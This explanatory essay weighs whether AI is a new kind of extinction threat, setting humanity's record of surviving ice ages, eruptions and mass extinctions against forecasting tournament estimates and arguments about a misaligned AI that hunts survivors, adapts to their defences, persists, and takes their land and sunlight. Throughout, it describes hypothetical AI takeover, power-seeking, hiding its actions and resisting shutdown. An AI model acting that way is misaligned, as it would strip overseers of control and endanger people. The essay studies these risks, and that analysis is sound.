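# Is AI a new kind of extinction threat? What surviving past catastrophes shows, and who has to prove what

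## What the dispute is about

Some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. Others think this is very unlikely, partly because of history. Humans have survived ice ages, eruptions, plagues and world wars, and complex life before them survived asteroid impacts and mass extinctions, so a danger that killed everyone would have to do what no earlier danger has done. The first group replies that none of those dangers was trying to defeat humanity. An AI system with aims of its own might pursue the survivors of a catastrophe, which an asteroid cannot do, or might at least stop them from rebuilding.

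Nick Longrich, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Bath, made a short version of the historical argument in an essay on threats to the species in general, first published in The Conversation as *Will humans go extinct?*. He wrote that Homo sapiens has survived "over 250,000 years of ice ages, eruptions, pandemics, and world wars" and could easily last as long again. He allowed that a disaster might destroy civilization and kill most people, but he expected the survivors to scavenge, farm or hunt, and carry on.

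AISafety.info, a team of specialists and volunteers concerned with AI risk, grants nearly all of this in *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, including that many people would probably outlive a global nuclear war. But it denies that the same reasoning applies to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, that has taken control of the world. Such a system would amount to an industrial civilization of its own, which "isn't confined to a blast radius, like a nuclear explosion". People in remote places would die of its waste heat, or lose their land and sunlight to its machinery, without the AI ever targeting them. "Trying to win" is therefore a loose phrase, since the reply depends on a system that pursues something, persists when it meets obstacles, and does not need the conditions that humans need.

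The exchange reached a wide audience in September 2026. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, traces the latest alarm to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who publicly resigned from the AI company Anthropic on September 8. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), then said he personally put the chance of extinction from AI within a decade above 10 percent.

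### What people claim when they say AI could cause extinction

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* describes the two broad routes to extinction that specialists usually have in mind. People could turn a very powerful AI into a weapon, or they could lose control of it.

Loss of control in its familiar form begins with misaligned AI, a system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. This can happen because designers often cannot measure what they want, so they train the system on a stand-in. A system that gets very good at the stand-in may score well in ways nobody would have approved. Resources, freedom of action and continued operation would help with almost any task, so a capable system might seek them whatever its final aim, and treat human interference as an obstacle. This reasoning does not require the system to be conscious or to hate people. Sienicki and Sienicki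 (2026) lay it out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* and stress that it is conditional. Whether a system behaves this way depends on how people built it and what limits they set, and it does not follow that every capable AI must seek power.

Misuse requires no such defect. The system does exactly what its user asks, and the user wants, say, a pathogen.

People can also lose control of AI gradually, without malice or an accident. Companies and governments hand one decision after another to AI systems because the systems do the work better or more cheaply. Each handover may be sensible on its own, but together they can weaken the skills and institutions people would need to challenge the results or take the decisions back. Sienicki and Sienicki also cite careless organizations and competitive pressure, either of which can lead to systems being used before the safeguards are ready.

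The dispute concerns future systems. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that today's systems could not make humanity lose control. To do that, they would have to get much better at long-range planning, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown. Axios adds that some AI agents (systems that carry out a task in many steps with little supervision) have recently acted on their own in harmful ways that resemble the behavior people fear.

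### Three outcomes and three levels of recovery

Human extinction means that no member of Homo sapiens is left alive, so a catastrophe that kills billions but leaves any survivors is not extinction. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise cited in *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, used a broader definition that counted anything under 5,000 survivors as extinction.

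Civilizational collapse is a large and lasting loss of institutions, industry and technology while people survive. It could go on for centuries and still end in recovery, and Sienicki and Sienicki rank it beside extinction only if the capacity to rebuild is permanently lost. Permanent disempowerment means that people survive but permanently lose any real influence over their collective future. They might be numerous and rich when it happens.

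These outcomes call for different evidence. Showing that AI could wreck the world economy is not enough to show that it could end civilization. To show that it could cause extinction, someone would also have to explain what would kill the people who survived the end of civilization, who would be scattered and would depend on machines to different degrees. Even an AI takeover might stop short of extinction. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources available to an AI, so even a weak motive to keep humans alive could be enough. But if the AI were in such a hurry that a month's delay would be a serious loss to it, a large fraction of humanity might die anyway.

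The distinctions also make it hard to compare many of the probabilities people quote as p(doom), shorthand for the chance of an AI catastrophe. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has said 99.99 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, has said 10 to 20 percent, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said 10 to 25 percent for a catastrophic outcome. Axios points out that some people who give such figures mean literal extinction while others include collapse or loss of control, so the estimates may not be for the same event. Hinton himself calls them wild guesses.

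"Recovery" can also mean three different things. A population recovers when the survivors have enough children. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. Organized society recovers when people rebuild government, trade and industry, though not necessarily in their earlier forms. The biosphere recovers when new species take the place of the lost ones, perhaps eventually including another intelligent species.

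Life recovered after every mass extinction, but the species that died out did not return, so that history is reassuring about the biosphere and much less so about a large, intelligent species like ours. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) reviews which traits helped animals survive mass extinctions. It finds that small bodies, broad diets and the ability to shelter were among them, but that intelligence did not reliably help. The paper also notes, however, that no earlier species was intelligent enough to foresee an asteroid and do something about it.

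### How the risk divides

Write p_cat for the probability that AI causes a civilization-scale catastrophe, and Q for the probability that humanity avoids extinction, given that such a catastrophe has happened. The decomposition that Sienicki and Sienicki use then gives, for extinction:

**extinction risk through a catastrophe = p_cat × (1 − Q)**

This is the ordinary rule for the probability that two things both happen. It holds whether or not they share causes, but it can't be used to forecast anything without numbers. Sienicki and Sienicki define Q more strictly, as the chance of avoiding extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment all at once, so their Q can't be higher than one that covers only extinction.

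Outcomes that happen without a catastrophe need a separate term, added to the product. This term could be larger than the product for permanent disempowerment, since a slow handover of decisions involves no disaster. Examples are harder to find for extinction, though a population that dwindled away over many generations would count.

The extinction risk depends heavily on Q, as some illustrative figures show. Let p_cat be 10 percent. If Q is 99.9 percent, one such catastrophe in a thousand ends in extinction, so the risk is 10 percent × 0.1 percent, or 0.01 percent. If Q is 50 percent, the risk is 5 percent. The second risk is 500 times the first, although both parties agree on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. With the higher Q, the extinction risk would be only 0.1 percent even if a catastrophe were certain.

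The survival record, the history of catastrophes that humans or complex life have come through, bears mainly on Q. It includes only disasters that happened and left survivors. AI caused none of them, so counting them cannot show how often AI will cause one. The history of inventions does bear on p_cat. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* argues that the mere presence of a new technology cannot raise the estimate far above the historical rate, because people have developed many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe on the scale it considers. That is a reason to expect fewer AI catastrophes, but it leaves open how many people would survive one.

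Q is an average over whatever catastrophes remain possible, so it can fall even as the overall risk falls, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out. Suppose, again only for illustration, that AI has a 9 percent chance of causing a disaster that some people are sure to survive, and a 1 percent chance of causing one with a 50 percent chance of killing everybody. Then p_cat is 10 percent, Q is 95 percent and the extinction risk is 0.5 percent. If better safeguards prevent all of the milder disasters and half of the severe ones, Q drops to 50 percent, but the extinction risk halves to 0.25 percent. For the same reason, a high survival rate across the mix of past disasters need not hold for a different mix.

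Experts disagree about much the same things in recorded arguments. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used an ensemble of language models to break guests' statements about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises, then looked for the premises on which optimists and pessimists contradicted each other. On existential risk, about two-thirds of the root disagreements concerned causes or forecasts, 19 percent concerned present facts, and 11 percent concerned values. The exact shares deserve less trust than the ranking, because podcast guests are an odd sample and language models did most of the sorting, with human reviewers checking a portion of the extracted arguments.

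In one comparison, Koçak and colleagues examine the disagreement between Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher and optimist, and Yampolskiy. Both treat extinction as unacceptable. LeCun argues that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough in history, in a repeated game of cat and mouse. Yampolskiy answers that an existential failure allows no second chance. Koçak and colleagues attribute the disagreement to three questions: whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety work to keep pace, whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and whether the historical pattern of countermeasures applies to an unrecoverable failure.

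### Past cases and the burden of proof

Estimating Q or p_cat requires deciding which past cases AI resembles. Those cases are the reference class, and the base rate is how often an outcome has occurred among them. The choice of class can determine the estimate. The base rate of human extinction is zero among the disasters that Homo sapiens has faced, but close to 100% among human species. Neanderthals, Denisovans and Homo erectus all vanished, as Longrich acknowledges in his essay in The Conversation.

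In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh sorts the possible causes of extinction into threats from outside, such as an asteroid, and threats that people create, such as war or a physics accident. AI belongs to the second group, and any record of surviving human-made dangers that could reach the whole world is far shorter than 250,000 years. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) draws a benchmark from each of several reference classes for human extinction, for AI capturing the resources available to humanity, or for both.

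When such estimates conflict, people ask who has the burden of proof, a phrase they use in two senses. In an argument, it means the duty to give reasons for a claim before others need to accept it. A commenter under *I believe some AI doomers are overconfident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that people who predict an AI catastrophe have this duty, and thinks they have given more than enough evidence to meet it. The commenter adds that whoever chooses the baseline has the real power in the debate.

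In a decision, the burden of proof determines which side loses, and so what is done, when the evidence is inconclusive. Vermeer argues that the precautionary principle, roughly "better safe than sorry", should not lead people to shut down AI development, because they care a great deal about the likely benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. Under this rule, development continues when the evidence is inconclusive, but someone could accept all of his estimates and still want the opposite rule.

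Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the starkest position, in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that if developers rush into building systems smarter than humans, AI is overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone than to keep people alive. Redwood Research takes more seriously the possibility that people would survive an AI takeover, though perhaps with enormous loss of life. Vermeer thinks extinction would be very hard to bring about, even on purpose, but still favors spending on AI safety. LeCun thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable. Franzen worries less about AI killing humanity than about people using AI to oppress and kill one another.

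## The case from past survival

The strongest form of the historical argument is that AI might kill billions of people, but it would be hard to kill everyone else on every continent and inhabited island, including people who hardly use modern technology.

### Numerous, dispersed and inventive

In *Discussion Thread*, Tremlett (2025) asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum whether it was better to reduce the chance of "our" extinction or to improve the futures in which "we" survive. (The forum serves a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good.) Peter Wildeford answered that "human extinction is very hard", and that much of the risk of global catastrophe therefore involves outcomes other than extinction. Matthew Barnett saw very few plausible ways for all intelligent life from Earth to die out within a century.

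The commenter who defended Barnett's view most fully in that debate put the probability at around 1 percent for this century. The argument began with the geological record. Vertebrates came onto land more than 360 million years ago, and no extinction since then has removed every species capable of complex thought. After the worst extinctions, vertebrates recovered and eventually evolved larger brains. Humans can also plan, and they have settled in nearly every climate. They are so numerous that one event is unlikely to reach them all, and their technology increasingly lets them detect and deal with threats. The commenter expected that weapons able to kill everyone would probably arrive alongside new means of escape, such as settlements in space.

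The 1 percent estimate is for the extinction of all intelligent life that originates on Earth, including AI, because the debate defined "we" that way. If AI systems killed every person and carried on, that would not count as extinction. William Kiely, another participant, ignored the definition for this reason when he voted. The commenter's points about human numbers, range and planning also apply to human survival, but the point that future machines might be tougher than any animal does not.

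Longrich's essay in The Conversation makes the case for Homo sapiens alone. Humans have the largest geographic range of any mammal, so a disaster that ruins one habitat leaves people in others. They also eat thousands of kinds of plants and animals. Longrich gives most weight to their ability to adapt through culture, which works much faster than genes. Whales needed millions of years to evolve flippers and sonar, whereas people invented fishhooks, boats and fish-finders within millennia. He adds that even if a pandemic or nuclear war killed 99 percent of humanity, millions would be left to rebuild.

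The arithmetic supports him. A disaster that killed 99 percent of 8 billion people would leave 80 million. A second of the same severity would leave 800,000, and a third would leave 8,000. These figures assume that each disaster kills the same share of whoever remains. The second could kill a smaller share if the survivors of the first were unusually hard to reach, or a larger share if they were too weak to cope.

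Quartz's *Humanity will outlive climate change and nuclear war* compares humans to ants, which are easy to kill in large numbers but too numerous and dispersed to wipe out. In its hypothetical war, nuclear weapons destroy the 10,000 most populous urban areas and kill everyone in them, about 1.6 billion people. Some 6 billion would still be alive a month later. The calculation leaves out famine, which could raise the death toll enormously if smoke blocked the sunlight. The essay accepts that an asteroid or a gamma-ray burst (radiation from a collapsing star) could wipe out humanity. It argues only that humans could not do so themselves, and it does not consider AI.

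Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament applied the same reasoning to AI. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Hadshar quotes the teams' recorded arguments in a summary written with the Forecasting Research Institute, which organized the tournament. One team observed that two million people live in the Sahara and that perhaps ten thousand people belong to uncontacted tribes that need nothing from the wider world. Another expected the world's armed forces to attack a hostile AI while it was still trying to get control of mines, robot factories and chip supplies.

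Several teams also doubted that an AI would make the effort to kill people in remote places. Even a "paperclip maximizer", the standard example of an AI that pursues a trivial goal without limit, would be unlikely to search every small island and jungle village for raw material. One team compared remote tribes to raccoons, which an AI would have no reason to exterminate because they pose no threat to it.

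Anyone can check how widely people are spread over the Earth, but we can't determine from past eruptions and impacts whether an AI would leave them alone. That requires predicting the AI's motives and the side effects of whatever else it does.

### What the forecasters expected

Under the tournament's broad definition of extinction, superforecasters gave a median forecast of 0.38 percent for extinction from AI by 2100, and AI experts gave 3 percent. For 2030, the medians were 0.0001 percent and 0.02 percent.

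The superforecasters also estimated the risks from other causes, and the table gives their medians for 2100. Comparing the estimates shows how much the forecasters relied on the idea that killing everyone is difficult.

| Cause | Catastrophe (over 10% of people die within five years) | Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
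| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Causes outside human control, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |

The last column is a rough guide to 1 − Q, the chance that a catastrophe of each kind ends in extinction. It is rough because the two medians in each row may come from different people, and an extinction that took longer than five years might not count as a catastrophe here. The pathogen figures come from a separate survey after the tournament.

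Even so, the differences are large. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons. Their medians imply that about one in 54 nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with more than one in six AI catastrophes. The AI experts' medians, 12 percent for AI catastrophe and 3 percent for AI extinction, imply one in four. The superforecasters' low figure for AI extinction therefore comes more from a low p_cat than from confidence that people would survive a catastrophe. Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament*, a commentary on the results, suggests that AI may have ranked highest for extinction because it "can deliberately hunt down survivors".

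The forecasts also depend on whether powerful AI arrives. A follow-up survey asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, defined roughly as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labor, would arrive by 2070. Hadshar reports that, among those who answered, the median forecast for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent for superforecasters and from 2 percent to 6 percent for experts.

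These numbers are rough estimates. A comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* cites a related survey of the public, in which asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute replied that the wording probably affected tournament participants less, since many experts had already thought about the question and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two groups still disagreed after four months, with neither materially changing the other's views despite incentives to share their best arguments.

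Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers, and these reflect especially badly on the superforecasters. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3 percent and experts 8.6 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. This is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' low expectations of AI progress, and so perhaps their low p_cat. It doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction, because accuracy on short-range questions across the whole tournament had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk.

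The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked a different panel about AI catastrophes, in a survey that closed in June 2026. According to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert puts the probability that AI will cause the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. These figures are relevant to p_cat but do not change Q.

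### Two mass extinctions

About 252 million years ago, at the end of the Permian period, huge volcanic eruptions in what is now Siberia set off the worst extinction known. The oceans warmed severely, and large parts lost their oxygen. *The timing and nature of marine ecosystem recovery* estimates that 81 to 94 percent of marine animal species died out. About 70 percent of species on land were lost, according to *A diverse diapsid tooth assemblage from the Early Triassic*.

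Life recovered from the end-Permian extinction at very uneven speeds. Ammonoids, shelled relatives of squid, diversified quite soon. Seabed communities did not begin their main recovery until the Middle Triassic, about 5 million years after the extinction, and *The main stage of recovery after the end-Permian mass extinction* reports that they were still recovering when that epoch ended, some 10 million years later. Land vertebrates regained their former diversity only in the Middle Triassic, or possibly the Late Triassic. *Palaeoecology of the Hiraiso Formation (Miyagi Prefecture, Japan)* describes the delay before full recovery as the longest after any mass extinction, and longer than the scale of the losses would suggest.

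The end-Cretaceous extinction, 66 million years ago, followed the impact of an asteroid roughly 10 kilometers wide in what is now Mexico. About three-quarters of all species died out, including every dinosaur except the birds. Some of the recovery was quick. *Rapid recovery of life at ground zero of the end-Cretaceous mass extinction* (Lowery et al., 2018) reports traces of organisms living in the crater within years of the impact, and a productive ecosystem there within 30,000 years. *Exceptional continental record of biotic recovery after the Cretaceous–Paleogene mass extinction* (Lyson et al., 2019) describes mammal fossils from Colorado. The variety of mammals there had doubled within about 100,000 years, and the largest were nearly as heavy as the largest before the impact. Worldwide, however, the number of species took millions of years to recover.

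Small bodies and broad diets helped animals survive this impact, as they did in other mass extinctions. Longrich's examples of survivors include omnivorous mammals, and predators such as alligators and snapping turtles that would eat almost anything. Small, cold-blooded animals could also go months without eating, whereas big animals with fast metabolisms needed a large, constant supply of food, so even a short break in the food chain could kill them.

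By these standards, humans' broad diet favors their survival, but their large, warm-blooded bodies count against it. Longrich adds that humans breed slowly, which makes it hard to recover from a population crash. Slow breeding contributed to the loss of mammoths and ground sloths once people began to hunt them.

### Human close calls

Mass extinctions are at best indirect evidence about human survival. The direct evidence comes from disasters that humans and their ancestors lived through. The most famous of these now looks much less like a narrow escape than it once did.

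About 74,000 years ago, the Toba volcano on the Indonesian island of Sumatra produced one of the largest eruptions of the last few million years. *Late Pleistocene human population bottlenecks, volcanic winter, and differentiation of modern humans* (Ambrose, 1998) proposed that the eruption caused years of severe cold and cut the human population to perhaps 10,000 or fewer. The idea fitted genetic evidence that modern humans descend from a fairly small population. People have since cited Toba as evidence both that humanity is fragile and that it can recover from a very small population.

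Later excavations do not fit the idea well. At Pinnacle Point, on the South African coast, Smith and colleagues found microscopic glass from the eruption in layers where people had lived (*Humans thrived in South Africa through the Toba eruption about 74,000 years ago*, 2018). People stayed through the eruption and used the site more heavily afterwards. In northern India, much closer to the volcano, Clarkson and colleagues found the same style of stone tools before and after the eruption (*Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago*, 2020). Kappelman and colleagues describe a site in Ethiopia where people seem to have coped with drier conditions by catching more fish (*Adaptive foraging behaviours in the Horn of Africa during Toba supereruption*, 2024).

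Mud from the bottom of Lake Malawi, in East Africa, provides evidence of how the eruption affected the climate. In *Subdecadal phytolith and charcoal records from Lake Malawi*, Yost and colleagues (2018) examined plant remains and charcoal in layers that each covered less than a decade. Just after the eruption, they found signs of reduced rainfall and the death of some mountain vegetation, but no change in lowland vegetation beyond its normal variation. They concluded that there was no volcanic winter in the area.

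A handful of sites cannot show that people did well everywhere. Groups elsewhere may have died out without leaving a trace, and the climate effects may have differed greatly from place to place. But a global near-extinction should have left a mark at one or more of these sites. The genetic evidence also has another explanation, since the small groups that left Africa to settle the rest of the world would have carried only part of the species' genetic variety with them. Toba is therefore not good evidence that humanity can recover from a population of a few thousand.

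Hu and colleagues (2023) described a much older candidate in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck during the Early to Middle Pleistocene transition*. They used the genomes of 3,154 living people to estimate how many ancestors humanity had at different times. This is possible because the size of a past population affects how many rare and common genetic variants its descendants carry. They inferred that only around 1,280 individuals were breeding from about 930,000 to 813,000 years ago, long before Homo sapiens, a fall of nearly 99 percent. The whole population would have been larger, since it included children and others who left no descendants.

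If this is right, human ancestors survived for more than 100,000 years at numbers that biologists would consider dangerous in a wild mammal. Critics doubt that it happened. In *Did our ancestors nearly die out?*, Ashton and Stringer (2023) pointed to archaeological sites from the same period, in Africa and beyond, that are hard to reconcile with a global collapse, though the people at those sites may not have been our ancestors. In *Insufficient evidence for a severe bottleneck in humans during the Early to Middle Pleistocene transition*, Cousins and Durvasula (2025) challenged the genetics, reporting that other statistical methods do not find the crash. The episode is too uncertain to rely on heavily, and it would be ambiguous evidence even if geneticists confirmed it. Surviving with 1,280 breeding adults would show that our ancestors could endure, but one bad epidemic or drought could have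 wiped out a population that small.

Smaller and more recent setbacks offer firmer evidence. Riris and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, compared 16 regions over up to 30,000 years. They used the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period as a stand-in for population, assuming that more people leave more material to date. Populations fell repeatedly and usually recovered. Those that had suffered more frequent downturns were better at withstanding and recovering from later ones, perhaps because they passed on what they had learned about storing food, moving or changing crops.

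That is good evidence that populations, and to some extent societies, can recover from regional crises. When numbers fell in one region, people elsewhere could move in, trade or share seed, but a worldwide disaster would leave no unaffected neighbors to do this. The dates also don't always show whether a population regrew or newcomers replaced it.

### What the recoveries had in common

In the cases where life or people recovered, the shock ended or at least eased. The darkness after the asteroid impact lifted, and Toba stopped erupting. After the end-Permian extinction, climate and ecosystems stayed unstable throughout the Early Triassic, as *A diverse diapsid tooth assemblage from the Early Triassic* notes, and land vertebrates regained their diversity only after that.

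Some places also escaped the worst effects. Robertson and colleagues (2004) argued in *Survival in the first hours of the Cenozoic* that debris falling back through the atmosphere after the asteroid impact heated the surface intensely, and that animals survived by sheltering underground or in water. Other researchers dispute how severe the heat was, but shelter would also have helped against the cold that followed. For humans, a coast with a steady supply of shellfish could be a refuge, as it may have been in South Africa after the Toba eruption. Neither kind of refuge needed to be large, as long as it could keep a breeding population alive until conditions outside improved.

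Nothing pursued the survivors of past catastrophes. A volcano has no way to find and target the people an eruption missed. Disease comes closer to pursuit, because survivors can carry it to one another, but a pathogen dies out when it has no one left to infect. One tournament team relied on this when it argued that humanity would survive even an extreme bioweapon if a single uncontacted tribe isolated itself completely.

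People have pursued other people, but the commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum debate argued that even genocidal campaigns have almost always aimed to destroy a rival group. The perpetrators meant to live, so some people would survive. Other species had no such protection from human hunters.

These conditions limit what we can infer from past survival. The record gives us good reason to expect a high Q after disasters that end, leave some places habitable and do not seek out survivors. A disaster that lacked one of these features would have fewer precedents, and one that lacked all three might have none that humans survived.

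### Life recovered, but most species did not

Another objection to the geological evidence, unrelated to AI, is that recovery did not bring back the species that had died out. After the end-Permian extinction, reptiles related to crocodiles and birds took over roles that other land animals had left empty, including those of large predators and plant-eaters. *Delayed recovery of non-marine tetrapods after the end-Permian mass extinction* describes permanent changes in the make-up of both animal and plant life on land. An ecologist counting species or food chains would call this recovery, even though different animals had replaced those that previously held these roles.

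Therapsids, the group that includes the ancestors of mammals, nearly disappeared in the end-Permian extinction. *Distributions of extinction times from fossil ages and tree topologies* cites a count of 41 therapsid genera from shortly before the extinction, of which only three survived. The true number of surviving lines was probably higher, because some left no fossils from the period and researchers can only infer them from later relatives. *Decoupling of morphological disparity and taxic diversity during the adaptive radiation* notes that some surviving groups dwindled and died out later, a pattern paleontologists call "dead clade walking".

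This weakens the argument that vertebrates came back after every extinction with larger brains. If humans died out and another intelligent species evolved millions of years later, that pattern would continue with no humans alive. The mass extinctions are alarming as evidence about any one species. Only 4 to 20 percent of marine species survived the end of the Permian, so a species picked at random from those seas had at best about a one in five chance of surviving.

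The obvious reply is that humans are nothing like a species picked at random. Most of those species lived in narrower ranges or ate fewer things, and none of them could build a shelter or move its food supply. Longrich says that widespread species fare better both during catastrophes and between them. There is good evidence that range matters, but Jablonski (1986), in *Background and mass extinctions*, studied fossil mollusks from the end of the Cretaceous and found that a genus was more likely to survive if the genus as a whole had a wide range. The ranges of its individual species, which had helped in ordinary times, made little difference. A mollusk genus could have several species spread across its range, whereas Homo has only one left.

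Culture is a better reason to treat humans as an exception, since it lets people prepare for a disaster they see coming. Longrich thinks that with a decade's warning of an asteroid, people could probably store enough food to carry much or most of the population through years of cold and darkness. He may be right, but nobody has tried it. The survivors of Toba, who had no warning and no granaries, are better evidence of what people can do, though they faced a far milder disaster than the end-Permian extinction.

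## The case that AI differs in kind

People who think AI breaks the pattern of past recoveries point to what would happen after the disaster. An asteroid does its damage once, and then conditions slowly improve for whatever is still alive. A capable misaligned AI would still be there to observe the survivors and respond to what they did, and it might have its own uses for the land and sunlight they needed.

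The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of part of this argument in *Existential Risks* (2002), which separated global disasters that humanity can endure from those that would destroy it or cripple it permanently. People learned to cope with wild animals, earthquakes, epidemics and world wars by trial and error, which was possible because even the worst of these left the species alive. With a danger that could end the species, he wrote, "there is no opportunity to learn from errors". The same is true of a large enough asteroid, so this doesn't set AI apart. The claim of a difference in kind depends on four other things an AI might do, each of which would remove something that past survivors relied on.

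### What an AI could do that an asteroid cannot

An AI could choose its targets. Some animals survived the end-Cretaceous impact by sheltering from it, but an AI able to find and attack refuges would remove one condition of past recoveries, that some places escaped the worst. This matters most at the level of the population, which can regrow from a single surviving breeding group. But an AI that can choose its targets could also spare people who are no danger to it, such as those in a fishing village. Choosing targets lowers Q only if the AI has some reason to kill such people, or if it expects them to become a danger, for example by building a rival AI.

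An AI could also change its methods when people defended themselves. Weather does not adapt to granaries, so a granary works as well in the tenth bad winter as in the first. Storing food or moving may have helped past populations through repeated downturns, but those lessons would be less useful against an opponent that had studied the same events and planned around them. This would mainly hurt organized society, because people who are rebuilding need to pass on methods that keep working. Wars and epidemics also involve some adaptation, so this ability separates AI more clearly from asteroids and volcanoes than from other past catastrophes.

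Persistence would matter at every level, because earlier shocks ended or eased, while an AI that kept running and kept its aims would have no natural end. Survivors might hide from it for a generation, but to rebuild industry they would need mines and power stations, which are hard to conceal. Recovery would therefore probably fail first at the level of society, perhaps with a small population surviving. All this assumes self-sufficient AI, meaning systems that could maintain their own power and hardware without human labor. AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might …* (TAI stands for transformative AI) warns that a system that killed everyone before it could run its whole supply chain would risk destroying itself.

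The remaining property is competition for energy and land, which requires no hostility. When the darkness lifted after the asteroid impact, the sunlight was free for whatever grew back, and the dead had left habitats open for other animals to fill. An AI with a large industry of its own would be using the sunlight, the land and the minerals. Past recoveries depended on nobody else wanting the resources they needed, a condition so basic that the historical argument rarely mentions it. Such an AI would remove that condition. The biosphere has come back from every earlier catastrophe, but it would suffer along with the population and society. Competition is also the best answer to the tournament team that compared remote tribes to raccoons, because people who clear a forest get rid of its raccoons without hunting any.

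These properties belong to a system that acts on its own. If terrorists used an AI only to design a pathogen, the pathogen would spread like any other, however deadly it was, and could not seek out people on an isolated island. The case for a difference in kind therefore applies to loss of control, and to misuse only when someone starts a system that nobody can stop.

### Why nature might not recover either

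According to an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, nature could recover if humanity destroyed itself in a nuclear war, but not if an AI wiped us out. Many people find some comfort in the thought that forests would eventually cover the cities after a nuclear war, since sunlight and soil would be available again to anything that could use them. But an AI that had wiped out humanity would already be using them, far more capably than plants or animals could. Humans have taken over much of the biosphere in a similar way and driven out species that could not keep up.

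The argument also extends from the land to the whole planet, because for some goals more energy and matter are always useful. A planet is an inefficient way to store matter, since millions of tons of rock lie beneath each square meter of surface. A sufficiently advanced AI might use self-replicating factories to mine the Earth away and build structures in space that capture much of the Sun's output. Most complex life would end long before the planet was dismantled if the AI's industry blocked most of the sunlight or badly overheated the oceans.

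Readers of the argument objected that an AI might care slightly about nature. They argued that many people value conservation, that it may be a fairly simple goal for an AI to acquire, and that one planet would be a tiny share of the resources the AI could expect to control. The author replied that the claim covered only cases in which AI had already killed every human. One critic agreed that an AI that cared about nature would probably spare some people too, but proposed an exception in which an AI might have to exterminate humanity to take power reliably, yet have no such reason to exterminate forests and animals.

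The two ended up fairly close. The author estimated a less than 0.1 percent chance that nature would survive if AI drove humans extinct, and the critic estimated around 1 percent. But the critic raised the chance to tens of percent if AI killed most people, because in most of those futures the AI would have kept a few humans alive. These are two people's guesses, but they illustrate a difference from the mass extinctions in the fossil record, after which the biosphere recovered whatever happened to any particular species. After an AI takeover, the last humans and the rest of nature would both depend on whether the AI left them room to live.

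### Whether another intelligent species could follow

If a disease killed every human and affected no other species, chimpanzees and other clever animals would still be alive, and their descendants might eventually build a civilization. Some writers on the forum therefore sort existential risks by what they leave alive. One of them multiplies two probabilities:

**chance that Earth permanently loses intelligent life = chance of human extinction from a given cause × chance that no other intelligent species evolves afterwards**

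The author compares a pathogen that has a 1 percent chance of ending humanity within a century with a 15-kilometer-wide asteroid that has a 0.01 percent chance. The pathogen is 100 times as likely to end humanity, but the asteroid would also kill every land vertebrate heavier than 25 kilograms. The author supposes a 70 percent chance that no intelligent species would follow humanity after the pathogen, and a 95 percent chance after the asteroid. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.7 percent for the pathogen and 0.0095 percent for the asteroid, which makes the pathogen about 74 times as serious. In the original example, each event killed 99 percent of people, which the author later conceded to a reader would probably not end humanity. The same multiplication works for events that do kill everyone.

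The author expects that an AI system that had destroyed humanity would also destroy any equally intelligent beings that evolved afterwards. The second factor, the chance that no later species takes humanity's place, would therefore be 100 percent. This would make an AI disaster only about 1.4 times as serious as an equally likely extinction by pathogen. It would be ten times as serious if intelligence evolved so readily that the chance of no later species after the pathogen was only 10 percent.

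Nobody knows how readily intelligent life evolves. The author guesses that another intelligent species might take 1 million years to appear after the pathogen and 100 million after the asteroid, and that Earth will stay habitable for roughly another 600 million years. One reader objected that humans took the planet's whole history, about 4.6 billion years, to evolve. The author thought this too pessimistic, because complex animals would survive most of these disasters and evolution would not have to start over. Both were reasoning from a single species, humans. Another reader pointed out that if intelligence evolves easily, it may also be easier to build, so evidence that intelligent life would return quickly would be a reason to expect dangerous AI sooner.

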